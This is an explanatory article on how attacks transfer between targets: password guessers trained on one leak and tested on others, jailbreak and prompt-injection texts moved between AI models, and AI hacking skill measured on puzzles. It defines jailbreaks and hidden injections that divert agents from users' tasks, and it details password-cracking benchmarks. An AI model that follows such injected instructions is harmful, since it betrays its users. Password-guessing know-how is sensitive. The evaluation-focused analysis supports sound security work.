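# How attacks trained on one population perform on another, and how AI evaluations should report it

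## What is trained, what it is used against, and what is counted as success

An attack transfers when it succeeds against a target other than the one it was developed on. Security researchers use the word for password-guessing programs, which are trained on passwords from one website's users and then used to guess those of another's, and for pieces of text that get an AI model to ignore its safety rules. People who test AI models for hacking ability rely on a looser version of this idea when they treat a model's score on practice puzzles as a sign of what it could do to a real network.

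Passwords are the plainest example. In 2009, a file of passwords leaked from RockYou, a US social site for games and photo slideshows. The FTC (2012), the US consumer-protection regulator, charged that the company had stored passwords as plain, readable text and that hackers had obtained the personal information of 32 million members. The file became public, and researchers have trained password-guessing programs on it ever since. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) trained six such programs on RockYou passwords and then ran them against passwords leaked from LinkedIn in 2012.

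In that experiment, RockYou is the source and LinkedIn is the target. A source is the dataset, site, model or task set on which someone developed an attack or a skill. A target is the dataset, site, model or system against which someone then uses it. Transfer means success on a target that differs from the source. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, under a stated rule for what counts as an attempt and as a success.

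LinkedIn users tended to choose longer passwords than RockYou users. Corrias and colleagues found that 26% of RockYou passwords have exactly six characters and 3.5% have thirteen or more, compared with 9% and 18% of LinkedIn passwords. A guesser trained on RockYou will therefore use many of its guesses on short passwords, which LinkedIn users chose less often.

### How a test of a password guesser works

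Every guesser contains a password model, which estimates how likely people are to choose each possible string. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso, 2023) describes a guesser as trying the likeliest strings first and continuing until it succeeds or uses up its guess budget, the number of guesses the attacker can make. This budget varies enormously with the situation. Websites are supposed to keep only hashes, which are scrambled forms of the passwords that nobody can directly unscramble. An attacker who steals the hashes can work offline, scrambling each guess in the same way and comparing the results on private machines for as long as they can pay for the computing. An attacker who has to type guesses into a login page soon gets the account locked. Yu (2022), in *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey*, cites an estimate that a secure password should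 withstand up to a million online guesses, but finds it hard to set a number for offline guesses. Corrias and colleagues let their guessers make up to 500 million guesses.

A success rate without its budget is therefore close to meaningless. The most common measure in the field, according to *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022), is the β-success rate, where β stands for the number of guesses the attacker may make. For a guesser trained on one dataset and tested against another, Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020), in *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*, give the formula

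success rate = |L ∩ D| / |D|

where L is the list of guesses, D is the target's password file, and the bars count entries. If the list contains 300,000 of a target's million passwords, the rate is 0.30.

Testing a guesser on the passwords it learned from would reward memorization, so researchers divide a leaked file into a training set and a held-out test set for scoring. Corrias and colleagues use 80% for training and 20% for testing. They then remove duplicates from the test set and remove from the training set any password that also appears in the test set. Because duplicates are removed, a password such as 123456, which is common in almost every leak, counts once however many people chose it, and the success rate describes distinct passwords rather than accounts. Removing the overlap keeps the two sets separate, but the guesser then has to produce such passwords without having seen them,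 whereas a real attacker would keep the whole file.

When the training and test sets come from the same leak, Yu calls the test one-site, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) call it intra-site in *KAPG*. When they come from different leaks, the test is cross-site. Pasquini and colleagues object that the one-site test matches no real use. A site's administrator might want a guesser to warn users off weak passwords, but holds only hashes and has no readable passwords to train on. The administrator must instead train on a leak from a similar site, judging similarity by rough traits such as language and type of service. For a Swiss online bank, the ideal would be a leak from another Swiss online bank, if the administrator can find one.

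Researchers label even those rough traits inconsistently. Corrias and colleagues list RockYou as a gaming service and LinkedIn as a social site, while Yang and colleagues list RockYou as a social forum and LinkedIn as a job-hunting site. Corrias and colleagues give Russian as the language of a 2014 Gmail leak, and Yang and colleagues give English for a Gmail leak from the same year, though the two files differ in size and may be different subsets. So a claim that a guesser transfers "between similar sites" depends on how someone labelled the sites, unless the researchers have measured the similarity of the passwords themselves.

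### Three things that transfer

The literature speaks of transfer in all three of the cases below, but what moves from source to target is different in each.

| What moves | Source | Target | A success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained password guesser | A leaked password file | The passwords of another site's users | A guess that matches a password within the guess budget |
| A finished attack text | The AI model on which someone developed the text | Another model, or an agent built on one | An answer or action that meets the attacker's goal |
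| A model's general hacking skill | A set of exercises | Other exercises, a simulated network, a real network | A recovered flag, or a completed stage of an intrusion |

The two main kinds of attack text are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building weapons, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks because the attacker is the person typing to the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material that an AI agent will read while working, hoping to divert it from its user's task. The taxonomy defines an agent as software that can interact with its surroundings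 and take self-directed actions toward a goal that someone else has set.

A jailbreak usually targets a model, while a prompt injection targets a whole product, including the model, the tools it can use, its operator's standing instructions and any filters around it. Two companies' assistants built on the same model are therefore different targets, and an injection that works on one may fail on the other.

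A guesser and an attack text also fail in different ways. The guesser sends out millions of strings, so it loses part of its yield when the source and target fit poorly. An attack text is a single fixed string that either works or doesn't on a given request to a given model, apart from randomness in the model's answers. Its success rate is measured by trying it on many requests.

With hacking skill, evaluators hope a model's underlying ability will carry over from the source to the target, where nothing made for the source is used. The usual test is the capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle in which the solver proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network of computers where people or AI agents practise attack and defence. A model that has solved forty puzzles does not reuse those solutions on the range. It explores the network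 from scratch and can change its approach when something fails.

The word "source" is also least precise for AI models. Researchers know exactly which file a password guesser learned from, but outsiders seldom know what an AI model trained on. For them, the source is only the place where they measured the skill, and the model may have acquired it somewhere else. In the worst case, the model learned the answers instead of the skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, defines data contamination as training on benchmark questions that are later used as the test, which inflates the score. Finding a published solution during the test also inflates an agent's score. A contaminated score may show little more than recall of particular answers, which is of no use on a network that nobody has written up.

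### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A password guess or a flag can be checked by exact match, but scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the model's answer really complied. In most large studies, the judge is another AI model or a simple text-matching program.

A report also needs to state how many tries the attacker gets and how they are counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate in jailbreak studies is usually the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is one harmful request, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. A one-shot rule allows one try, while a best-of-many rule counts the goal as reached if any try succeeds. The two rules can give very different results. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance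 of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. If one laboratory measures success on the source by one rule and another measures it on the target by the other, the difference between their figures shows nothing about transfer.

Errors by the judge do subtler damage, because they can vary from one target to the next. In the simplest case, Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

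measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. They work through a case of two models with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second the shares are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks clearly weaker although the two are equally weak. This is a practical worry: other researchers had found that an older model, Claude 2.1, had a way of answering safely that their judges often mistook for compliance and that was rare in other models. Any study of transfer compares results across targets, so a judge checked on the source alone leaves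 the comparison open to this error.

### Why a test on the source does not settle the question

AI evaluators have to rely on transfer because they can test only a few models, a limited set of attacks and a fixed list of exercises, while their readers want to know about products, attackers and networks that were not in the test. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments base major decisions about releasing models partly on such evaluations, but that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, so the evaluations miss risks in new domains and on novel tasks. They also note that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, and that models from separate developers may share weaknesses. Whether an attack found on one model is likely to work on many others depends on how far they share its weaknesses.

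Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of trial patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, a doctor treats those figures as estimates for patients outside the trial. Similarly, a jailbreak success rate over a hundred harmful requests is an estimate for all the requests of that kind that an attacker might make. Applying the result to untested models requires a second inference, from the tested models to the others, which is harder to justify. Adding requests makes the first estimate more precise but doesn't help with the second, because two thousand requests put to one model are still evidence about only one model. Evaluators also usually test the models they can access rather than a random sample.

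The second step can produce large errors in either direction, as an invented example shows. An evaluator develops jailbreak texts on model A for 200 harmful requests, and 120 of them succeed, a rate of 60%. The evaluator reports that current models are vulnerable to this kind of attack about 60% of the time. Somebody then runs the same 200 texts, with the same single try and an equally accurate judge, on two models the evaluator had not used. On model B, 30 succeed, or 15%. On model C, 150 succeed, or 75%. As a forecast for other models, the 60% figure was four times too high for B and too low for C, and the evaluator could not have known from the results on A which error to expect.

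The 15% success rate on model B is ambiguous. B may be hard to jailbreak by any means, or the texts may have exploited quirks of A that B lacks, in which case an attacker who works on B directly may do far better. To find out, a second team develops a reference attack, meaning one of the same kind made on B itself, and runs it on the same 200 requests. If it succeeds on 36 of them, or 18%, the texts made on A were nearly as good as those made on B, and B is the harder target for this kind of attack. If it succeeds on 140, or 70%, B is about as exposed as A was, and anyone who took the 15% as a measure of B's safety has badly underestimated the danger. Researchers can express this comparison as a ratio called retention, but to compute it they need the reference attack, which they can't get by testing on A.

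## What theory says about how much success can be lost

Simple mathematics limits how far an attack's success rate can fall between source and target. The limit is easiest to follow for a password guesser, because a guesser with a fixed budget amounts to a set of strings, G. Let P(x) be the share of the source's users who chose password x, and Q(x) the share of the target's users who did. The guesser's success rate is the sum of these shares over all the strings in G, written P(G) for the source and Q(G) for the target. These rates are shares of accounts, but the same reasoning holds for distinct passwords if researchers remove duplicates first.

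### Raw drop and retention

Researchers can express the loss in two ways:

raw drop = P(G) − Q(G)

retention = Q(G) / Q(R)

Here R is the reference attack, with the same budget as G. The definitions also work for jailbreaks, with shares of requests in place of shares of accounts. In the earlier invented example, the raw drop from model A to model B is 45 points whichever reference attack is assumed, but retention is 83% measured against the weaker reference attack and 21% measured against the stronger.

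Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, raise the same problem for language models that developers train on one kind of text and use on another. They split the raw drop into two parts, which in the notation used here are

P(G) − Q(G) = [Q(R) − Q(G)] + [P(G) − Q(R)]

The first bracket is the shortfall, the success an attacker gives up by not having worked on the target. The second is the difference in difficulty between source and target, measured on each with an attack developed on it. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that scores 90 on its own kind of text and 75 on two others, B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, so 5 of the 15 lost points are shortfall and 10 come from B being harder. A model trained on C would score only 70 on C. The transferred model beats it, so retention is 107% and the whole drop comes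 from C being harder.

In tests of 21 models and more than 14,000 such shifts, Calderon and colleagues found that a harder target often explained a large raw drop. They also show that the raw drop and the shortfall have the same average when every dataset serves as both source and target, because the differences in difficulty cancel. These differences do not cancel in a study that makes its attacks on one easy source and tries them on a few hard targets.

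### Two bounds and a worked example

The total variation distance between two sites is the largest gap between their shares for any set of passwords whatever:

TV = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, when each password is equally common on both sites, to 1, when the sites have no password in common. The two expressions agree because the gap is widest for the set of all passwords that are more common on the source. Each site's shares add up to 1, so the source's excess on those passwords equals its deficit on all the others, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences.

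The raw drop, P(G) − Q(G), is at most TV, because TV is the maximum of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A, and G is one of those sets.

The shortfall takes one more step. Suppose the budget is k guesses, G holds the k most common passwords on the source, and R holds the k most common on the target, which makes R the best possible attack of that size. Then

Q(R) − Q(G) = [Q(R) − P(R)] + [P(R) − P(G)] + [P(G) − Q(G)]

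The first and last brackets are each at most TV. The middle one is zero or negative, because no set of k strings does better on the source than G. The shortfall is therefore at most 2 × TV. An example with one guess and two passwords shows why the factor of two is needed. If the source shares are 0.51 and 0.49 and the target shares are 0.41 and 0.59, the distance is 0.10. The attacker picks the first password and scores 0.41 on the target, where the best guess scores 0.59, so the shortfall is 0.18, which is more than the distance.

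A larger example has four passwords and allows two guesses.

| Password | Source share | Target share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| d | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The absolute differences add up to 1.0, so the distance is 0.5. An attacker who knows only the source guesses a and b, which score 0.8 on the source and 0.3 on the target. The best pair for the target is c and d, which scores 0.7. The raw drop is 0.5, equal to its limit, and retention is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The shortfall is 0.4. Its limit is 1.0, which adds no information because no success rate can exceed 1.

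If the attacker instead learns from the second site and attacks the first, the pair c and d scores 0.7 there and 0.2 on the first, where a and b would have scored 0.8, so retention is 25%. The distance and the raw drop are both still 0.5, but the attacker keeps a much smaller share of the possible success. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, call transfer inherently asymmetric and warn that symmetric distances can therefore misjudge it. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) lists total variation among the distances that miss the asymmetry.

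### How well one leak estimates another

Murray and Malone (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Password Dataset Distribution on Guessing*, apply the idea of a shortfall to real leaks. Their measure compares two orders of guessing, one guess at a time:

H(g) = Σ from k = 1 to g of [Q(tₖ) − Q(sₖ)]

where tₖ is the k-th most common password in the target and sₖ is the k-th most common in the sample that the attacker holds. H(g) is the shortfall after g guesses. A value of zero means that the sample has done as well as full knowledge of the target would have.

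They drew samples of 1,000 users' passwords from each of four leaks and used each sample to guess passwords in all four. The leaks ranged from 1,795 passwords (Compubits) to 32.6 million (RockYou), with Hotmail and the German site Flirtlife in between. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the sampled users from a leak before attacking it. For Compubits, Hotmail and Flirtlife, samples from the same leak did better than samples from the other leaks in every trial. For RockYou, though, two of the five RockYou samples did worse than four of the Flirtlife samples between 400 and 500 guesses.

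Sample size probably explains the exception. In one sample of 1,000 RockYou passwords, 984 were distinct. A sample like this reveals a handful of very popular passwords, but the order of the rest is mostly chance. It therefore has little advantage over a sample from another site that contains the same popular passwords.

Retention also depends on the size of the sample, because that determines how good the reference attack is. When Murray and Malone attacked the whole Flirtlife leak with samples of its own passwords, 1,000 passwords were enough to guess 14% to 15% of accounts, and 10,000 were enough for about 44%. If a guesser trained on another population cracked 10% of Flirtlife accounts, its retention would be roughly 70% against the smaller reference and 23% against the larger. Both figures would be correct, so a retention figure means little unless the researchers state how much target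 data the reference attack used.

### Covariate shift and the error bounds

Machine-learning theory treats transfer as a prediction problem. A program learns from labelled examples in one setting and then labels examples in another, as when a spam filter trained on one group's email is used for a new user. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) defines covariate shift as the case where the inputs change but the correct labelling rule does not. In the spam example, the new user receives different email but agrees with the group about what counts as spam.

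*Improving Password Guessing via Representation Learning* (Pasquini, Gangwal and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for the mismatch between the passwords a guesser trains on and those it attacks, which may come from users with another language or under another password policy. The term applies loosely, since a guesser doesn't assign labels, but it partly fits because only the passwords change between sites. On any site, a guess succeeds if it matches a password there.

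An evaluator can test the same jailbreak texts with the same 200 requests on two models. The inputs are then identical, and only the rule that determines which of them succeed changes. A method that corrects for covariate shift, which is a change in the distribution of inputs, therefore has nothing to correct.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow both things to change. Their first bound is

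target error ≤ source error + 2 × TV + disagreement between the two labelling rules

where the last term is the average difference between the two rules' labels, taken over the source's inputs or the target's, whichever gives the smaller figure. The bound can be applied to jailbreaks by taking the prediction "this text will succeed" for every request, so that the error is the failure rate. With identical requests the distance is zero, and the bound becomes

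failure rate on B ≤ failure rate on A + share of requests on which the outcomes differ

In the invented example, the failure rates were 40% on A and 85% on B, so the outcomes must have differed on at least 45% of the requests. This doesn't help in advance, because nobody can know the share of requests with different outcomes without running the texts on B. Experiments are needed to find out whether some measure of similarity between models predicts that share.

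Total variation is a harsh measure for this purpose, because it takes in every possible set of inputs, including sets on which no program of the kind under study would ever go wrong. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace it with a narrower distance d, and their main bound, leaving out an allowance for sampling error, is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The distance d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the chosen type, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Researchers can approximate it without any labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The more easily it succeeds, the further apart the two settings are. The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. If λ is large, no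 classifier of that type suits both settings, and training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target.

Estimating λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of it would have no need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiment on judging whether reviews were favourable, they assumed that λ was negligible. The target was clothing reviews, and when the source was book or DVD reviews, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They used the bound to show how the error would change with the amount of data and the distance between the two settings, not to estimate the error numerically. The predicted and measured curves had similar shapes.

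The narrower distance, d, is still the same in both directions, even when the error is not. Dong and colleagues show this weakness with points on a circle. A learner has to find a straight line through the centre, within 45 degrees of vertical, that divides the circle into two classes. The line crosses the circle at the top and bottom, so examples from those regions fix its position exactly, and the learner can then label the left and right sides without error. Examples from the sides don't determine the line's position, and even the best possible learner then mislabels a quarter of the points at the top and bottom on average.

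### When a result can be carried to a new population

A bound limits the loss but does not give the target's actual figure. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when an investigator can calculate that figure without repeating the experiment. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment in each age group, and New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

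effect in New York = Σ over ages z of (effect in Los Angeles at age z) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

An evaluator could treat a jailbreak test the same way. Suppose the jailbreak texts succeed on 80% of one kind of request and 20% of another. A test with equal numbers of each would give an overall rate of 50%. If attackers in practice make nine requests of the second kind for every one of the first, the expected rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%.

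The calculation is valid under a condition that Pearl and Bareinboim call S-admissibility. The investigator must have measured a set of characteristics, unaffected by the treatment, and when these are held constant, no other difference between the populations may influence the outcome. The condition can hold when the mix of requests changes but the model stays the same. It generally fails when the model changes, because the new model may refuse requests of either kind more or less often than the old one. The 80% and 20% then no longer apply, and reweighting the old results cannot correct for this. If investigators have no reason to believe that two populations share any mechanism, they can infer nothing about one from an experiment in the other.

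Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can make a result less accurate. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the investigators recorded language skill but not age. Skill rises with age but does not itself affect the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result holds in New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so investigators must know why the cities differ to decide whether to correct the result.

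Reweighting by password length can lead to this mistake. LinkedIn's passwords are longer than RockYou's, but reweighting a guesser's success at each length on RockYou by LinkedIn's lengths gives a sound forecast only if users of both sites who choose a given length also choose similar strings. The lengths alone are not enough to determine whether they do. Length is partly a by-product of a site's rules and of its users' languages and habits, much as language skill is a by-product of age, so two sites' twelve-character passwords may come from quite different people.

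### Where the theory stops

All these results need information about the target that an attacker or evaluator usually lacks. Pasquini and colleagues note that someone guessing passwords typically knows nothing about how the target's passwords are distributed. Even a large sample may not be enough, because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions can't be estimated accurately from finite samples. Murray and Malone's figures illustrate the error. They drew samples of 100,000 passwords from RockYou and used every distinct password in one sample as a guess against another. The guesses matched about 23,000 accounts. The other 77% of the second sample consisted of passwords that the first did not contain, so a direct comparison would put the two samples at least 0.77 apart, even though the true distance is zero because both came from the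 same file.

The bounds can also be very loose. Suppose that at each of two sites, half the users choose from the same few hundred common passwords in the same proportions, and the other half use long random strings. The distance is 0.5, so the bound on the shortfall permits complete failure, but a guesser that tries only the common passwords succeeds equally often at both sites. Both proofs still hold if the distance is restricted to sets of k strings, where k is the number of strings the attacker can try. This restriction makes the bounds much tighter here, much as Ben-David and colleagues' narrower distance does for classifiers.

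Worst-case reasoning remains pessimistic even so, as Dong and colleagues complain of this whole family of bounds. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a case where a learner has to find a cut-off on a line. The true cut-off is ½, source examples are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and target examples from 0 to 1. The usual distances come to at least ¼, which suggests that a quarter of the target might stay wrong however much source data the learner sees. In fact a wrong cut-off between 0 and 1 mislabels exactly twice as large a share of the target as of the source, so driving the source error to zero does the same for the target. They propose a measure with a direction, the transfer exponent ρ, defined by

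(target error)^ρ ≤ C × source error

for every classifier of the chosen type, where C is a constant and each error is the excess over the best classifier's. In this example ρ is 1 and C is 2. A larger ρ means that the source teaches less about the target, and the value can differ when source and target swap places.

Finally, these results hold P and Q fixed. A website that notices an attack may lock accounts or force password resets, and a developer who reads about a jailbreak may retrain the model to refuse it. The old Q then no longer describes the target. Pearl and Bareinboim come closest to addressing this, with a medical example. Once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers start selling products that lower it, which changes the population the finding was based on. Their method can recover the treatment's effect in the changed population, but only with new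 observations from it and an assumption about which mechanism has changed.

The attack is also fixed, because G is a list drawn up in advance. This fits a guesser working through its budget or an attacker pasting in a finished text. An AI agent exploring a network has no such list, because each step depends on the result of the last one, so neither the raw-drop bound nor the shortfall bound applies to it.

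## Password guessers tested on leaks they were not trained on

Password research offers some of the most complete measurements of transfer. Researchers who have leaks from several sites can train a guesser on each leak and test it against every site. The results form a transfer matrix, a table with sources as rows, targets as columns and a success rate in each cell. The cells where source and target are the same site show the success rates of the reference attacks. Readers can therefore calculate retention from the table alone, by dividing a transferred guesser's success rate by that of the guesser trained on the target.

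Most of these tests are untargeted, meaning the guesser produces one list of passwords and the attacker tries it on everyone. In a targeted attack, the guesser makes a separate list for each person from something the attacker already knows, such as a birthday or a password that person used elsewhere. An untargeted test needs only two files of passwords, while a targeted test needs email addresses or other details that connect passwords to people. Untargeted tests often allow hundreds of millions of guesses, as in an offline attack, while targeted tests often allow about a hundred, as at a login page.

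### Six guessers on sites that share a language

MAYA, a benchmark by Corrias and colleagues, tests six neural-network password guessers: FLA, PassGPT, PassGAN, PLR-GAN, PassFlow and VGPT2. The work took more than 15,000 hours of computing. The eight leaks date from 2009 (RockYou) to 2016 (the Italian mail service Libero) and range in size from 376,000 passwords (the dating site Ashley Madison) to 61 million (LinkedIn). The others are from the web-hosting company 000webhost, the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the Russian mail service Mail.ru, and Gmail. The cross-site tests use five of the leaks. They compare communities that share a language using RockYou, LinkedIn and 000webhost, and different cultures using RockYou, Mail.ru and Taobao. Each guesser makes 500 million guesses.

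FLA guessed 60% of the RockYou test passwords, even with those passwords removed from its training data. Many rare passwords seem to be slight variations on common ones, which may be why guessers can find them.

The main tests exclude passwords longer than 12 characters. LinkedIn has far more of these than RockYou, so the published rates overstate the guessers' success more on LinkedIn. The exclusion doesn't affect retention as long as neither guesser would have found the long passwords, because including them would then lower both rates by the same proportion.

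FLA, the strongest of the six on average, had these success rates, in percent:

| FLA trained on | Tested on LinkedIn | Tested on RockYou | Tested on 000webhost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 36.37 | 45.09 | 19.01 |
| RockYou | 31.53 | 60.47 | 17.31 |
| 000webhost | 22.81 | 26.72 | 32.28 |

FLA trained on RockYou guesses 60.47% of RockYou's test passwords and 31.53% of LinkedIn's. FLA trained on LinkedIn itself guesses 36.37% of LinkedIn's, so retention is 31.53/36.37, or 87%. Of the 28.94-point drop, 24.10 points come from LinkedIn being a harder target and 4.84 from training on RockYou instead of LinkedIn.

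In the opposite direction, FLA trained on LinkedIn has a higher success rate on RockYou (45.09%) than on LinkedIn (36.37%), so the raw drop is negative. Its retention is still only 75%, lower than in the direction where the success rate nearly halved, and this loss can't be seen from the two success rates alone.

Training on 000webhost transfers worst, with retention of 63% on LinkedIn and 44% on RockYou. About 93% of 000webhost passwords combine letters and digits, which Corrias and colleagues attribute to a site rule. Only 0.2% are entirely lower-case letters, compared with 42% on RockYou, so a guesser trained on 000webhost sees almost no examples of a type that is common on RockYou. In RockYou, 36% of passwords combine letters and digits, and FLA's retention from RockYou to 000webhost is somewhat better, at 54%.

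The 87% figure for LinkedIn also depends on which attack is the reference. When Corrias and colleagues trained FLA on 10 million LinkedIn passwords instead of the full training set of about 40 million, it guessed 41.05% of the test set. They call this an anomaly and do not explain it. Against this stronger reference, retention falls to 77%. This is the better estimate because the stronger reference is closer to what an attacker with LinkedIn data could achieve.

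A weak reference may also explain why four other guessers, PassGAN, PLR-GAN, PassFlow and VGPT2, did better on LinkedIn when trained on RockYou than when trained on LinkedIn, with retention between 104% and 118%. Corrias and colleagues suspect that these weaker guessers learn only broad password habits, which the two sites share. Another possible cause is that the LinkedIn file lists nearly every password only once (60.59 million of its 60.65 million entries are distinct), whereas RockYou's file keeps its duplicates. Guessers therefore can't learn from the LinkedIn file which passwords are popular.

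### Across languages and cultures

The second set of tests changes language and culture as well as site. PassFlow, one of the weaker guessers at home, behaves quite differently from FLA here (success rates again in percent):

| Trained on | FLA on RockYou | FLA on Mail.ru | FLA on Taobao | PassFlow on RockYou | PassFlow on Mail.ru | PassFlow on Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou | 60.47 | 30.10 | 18.71 | 18.46 | 14.86 | 9.83 |
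| Mail.ru | 26.98 | 54.95 | 16.36 | 16.35 | 23.24 | 13.25 |
| Taobao | 23.77 | 20.94 | 45.53 | 19.55 | 20.20 | 18.49 |

FLA trained on RockYou guesses 18.71% of Taobao's passwords, while FLA trained on Taobao guesses 45.53%, so retention is 41%. The raw drop from RockYou to Taobao is 41.76 points, of which 26.82 come from training on the wrong population and 14.94 from Taobao being harder. Between RockYou and LinkedIn, by contrast, most of the drop came from the target being harder.

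Differences in how people choose passwords may explain why guessers do so much worse on leaks they were not trained on. About 28% of Taobao passwords are all digits, compared with 16% on RockYou, and only 15% of Taobao passwords are all lower-case letters. Mori, Watanabe and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Analysis of Three Language Spheres*, surveyed 1,101 people in China, Japan and the UK. Among those who built passwords from words or numbers, 44% of the Chinese participants used their birthday, compared with 17% of the Japanese and 6% of the British. The researchers also found that training a guesser with its targets' language in mind sped up guessing.

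A rule about which characters a password must contain can apparently reduce retention more than a change of language does. FLA's retention is 55% from RockYou to the Russian Mail.ru, but only 44% from 000webhost to RockYou, two sites that Corrias and colleagues list as English-speaking. These tests also represent each culture by a single site, so the drop in performance from an American gaming service to a Chinese shop includes any effect of differences between gamers and shoppers.

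### Which guesser transfers best

Corrias and colleagues measure how much of its success each guesser loses, in percentage terms, when it moves from the population it was trained on to other targets, and they give larger targets more weight in the average. Across cultures, FLA loses 58.53% and PassFlow 14.58%, so they retain about 41% and 85% of their success. Corrias and colleagues therefore rank PassFlow as the most robust of the six guessers. However, FLA still guesses more of the passwords from other cultures, 23.27% on average compared with 16.17% for PassFlow.

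Both rankings are correct. Users of a site want to know how many passwords an attacker could guess, and for them FLA is the greater threat, even though it would have done better if trained on that site's passwords. An evaluator who has tested a guesser only on the population it was trained on needs to know the loss to judge how misleading that result might be.

PassFlow guesses more of RockYou's passwords when trained on Taobao (19.55%) than when trained on RockYou itself (18.46%), so its retention is 106%. This is mainly because it guesses few of RockYou's passwords even when trained on RockYou, and it does not show that Chinese shoppers' passwords are a particularly good guide to American gamers' passwords. FLA's retention for the same move is only 39%, but it guesses 23.77% of RockYou's passwords, more than PassFlow does with either training set.

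Comparing password guessers only on the leaks they were trained on can lead to the wrong choice for a target from another culture. PassGPT guesses 37.21% of passwords on average when trained and tested on the same leak, almost three times PassFlow's 12.76%. Across cultures, PassGPT falls to 14.24%, below PassFlow's cross-cultural rate.

### What happens to passwords that both sites share

Researchers have to decide how to handle passwords that appear in almost every leak. Corrias and colleagues describe removing overlaps only when the training and test sets come from the same leak. They do not specify whether, for a guesser trained on RockYou and tested on LinkedIn, they also remove the passwords in LinkedIn's test set from the RockYou training data. If they don't, that guesser has an advantage over the reference guesser.

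An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A test set has 100 passwords, 20 of them common on every site. The reference guesser, which never saw any of the 100, finds 12 of the common ones and 28 others, or 40 in total. The foreign guesser has all 20 common passwords in its training data and finds them plus 18 others, or 38 in total, so retention is 38/40, or 95%. A real attacker with a partial leak from the target would have seen the common passwords too and would find 48, which makes retention relative to that attacker 38/48, or 79%.

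In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) took the opposite approach and removed the shared passwords from the foreign test. They trained a guesser, also called PassGPT+, on about 9.5 million RockYou passwords of up to ten characters. With 100 million guesses, it found 22.53% of 2.4 million other RockYou passwords and 17.72% of an equally large sample from a leaked-password list dated 2020. They conclude that the guesser kept 79% of its match rate and that an attacker with one old leak is still effective eleven years later.

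The 79% is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source (17.72/22.53). Anand and colleagues call this ratio retention, but it mixes lost skill with a change in difficulty, because nobody trained a guesser on the 2020 list to serve as a reference attack. For FLA between RockYou and LinkedIn, this ratio would be 52%, while its retention as defined here was 87%.

Before drawing their sample, Anand and colleagues deleted every password from the 2020 list that also occurs in RockYou. This ensures that none of the guesser's successes were memorized, but it also removes passwords that were popular in 2009 and stayed popular, which are among the easiest to guess. The RockYou test set did not lose its popular passwords in this way. The training and test sets together contain almost all of the 11.9 million passwords in the filtered file, which suggests that the file listed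 nearly every password once. A random split would then have left about a fifth of RockYou's most popular passwords in the test set. The deletion therefore made the 2020 test harder for reasons unrelated to any change in people's habits. Treating the two lists equally would probably have given a ratio above 79%.

The removal also hides most of the practical danger, because a real attacker would try the RockYou file first. If a share s of the 2020 list also occurs in RockYou, then

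total success = s + (1 − s) × 17.72%

at a cost of some 12 million extra guesses. If s were 20%, a value chosen only for illustration, the attacker would succeed on 34% of the list.

Anand and colleagues found that the ratio rises with the number of guesses, and they take this as a sign that the guesser learned general structure instead of memorizing RockYou. Deleting RockYou's passwords from the 2020 sample could produce the same pattern. A guesser's earliest guesses are mostly popular passwords, and any that appear in RockYou can't match a password in the sample. These failed guesses affect the ratio less as the number of guesses grows.

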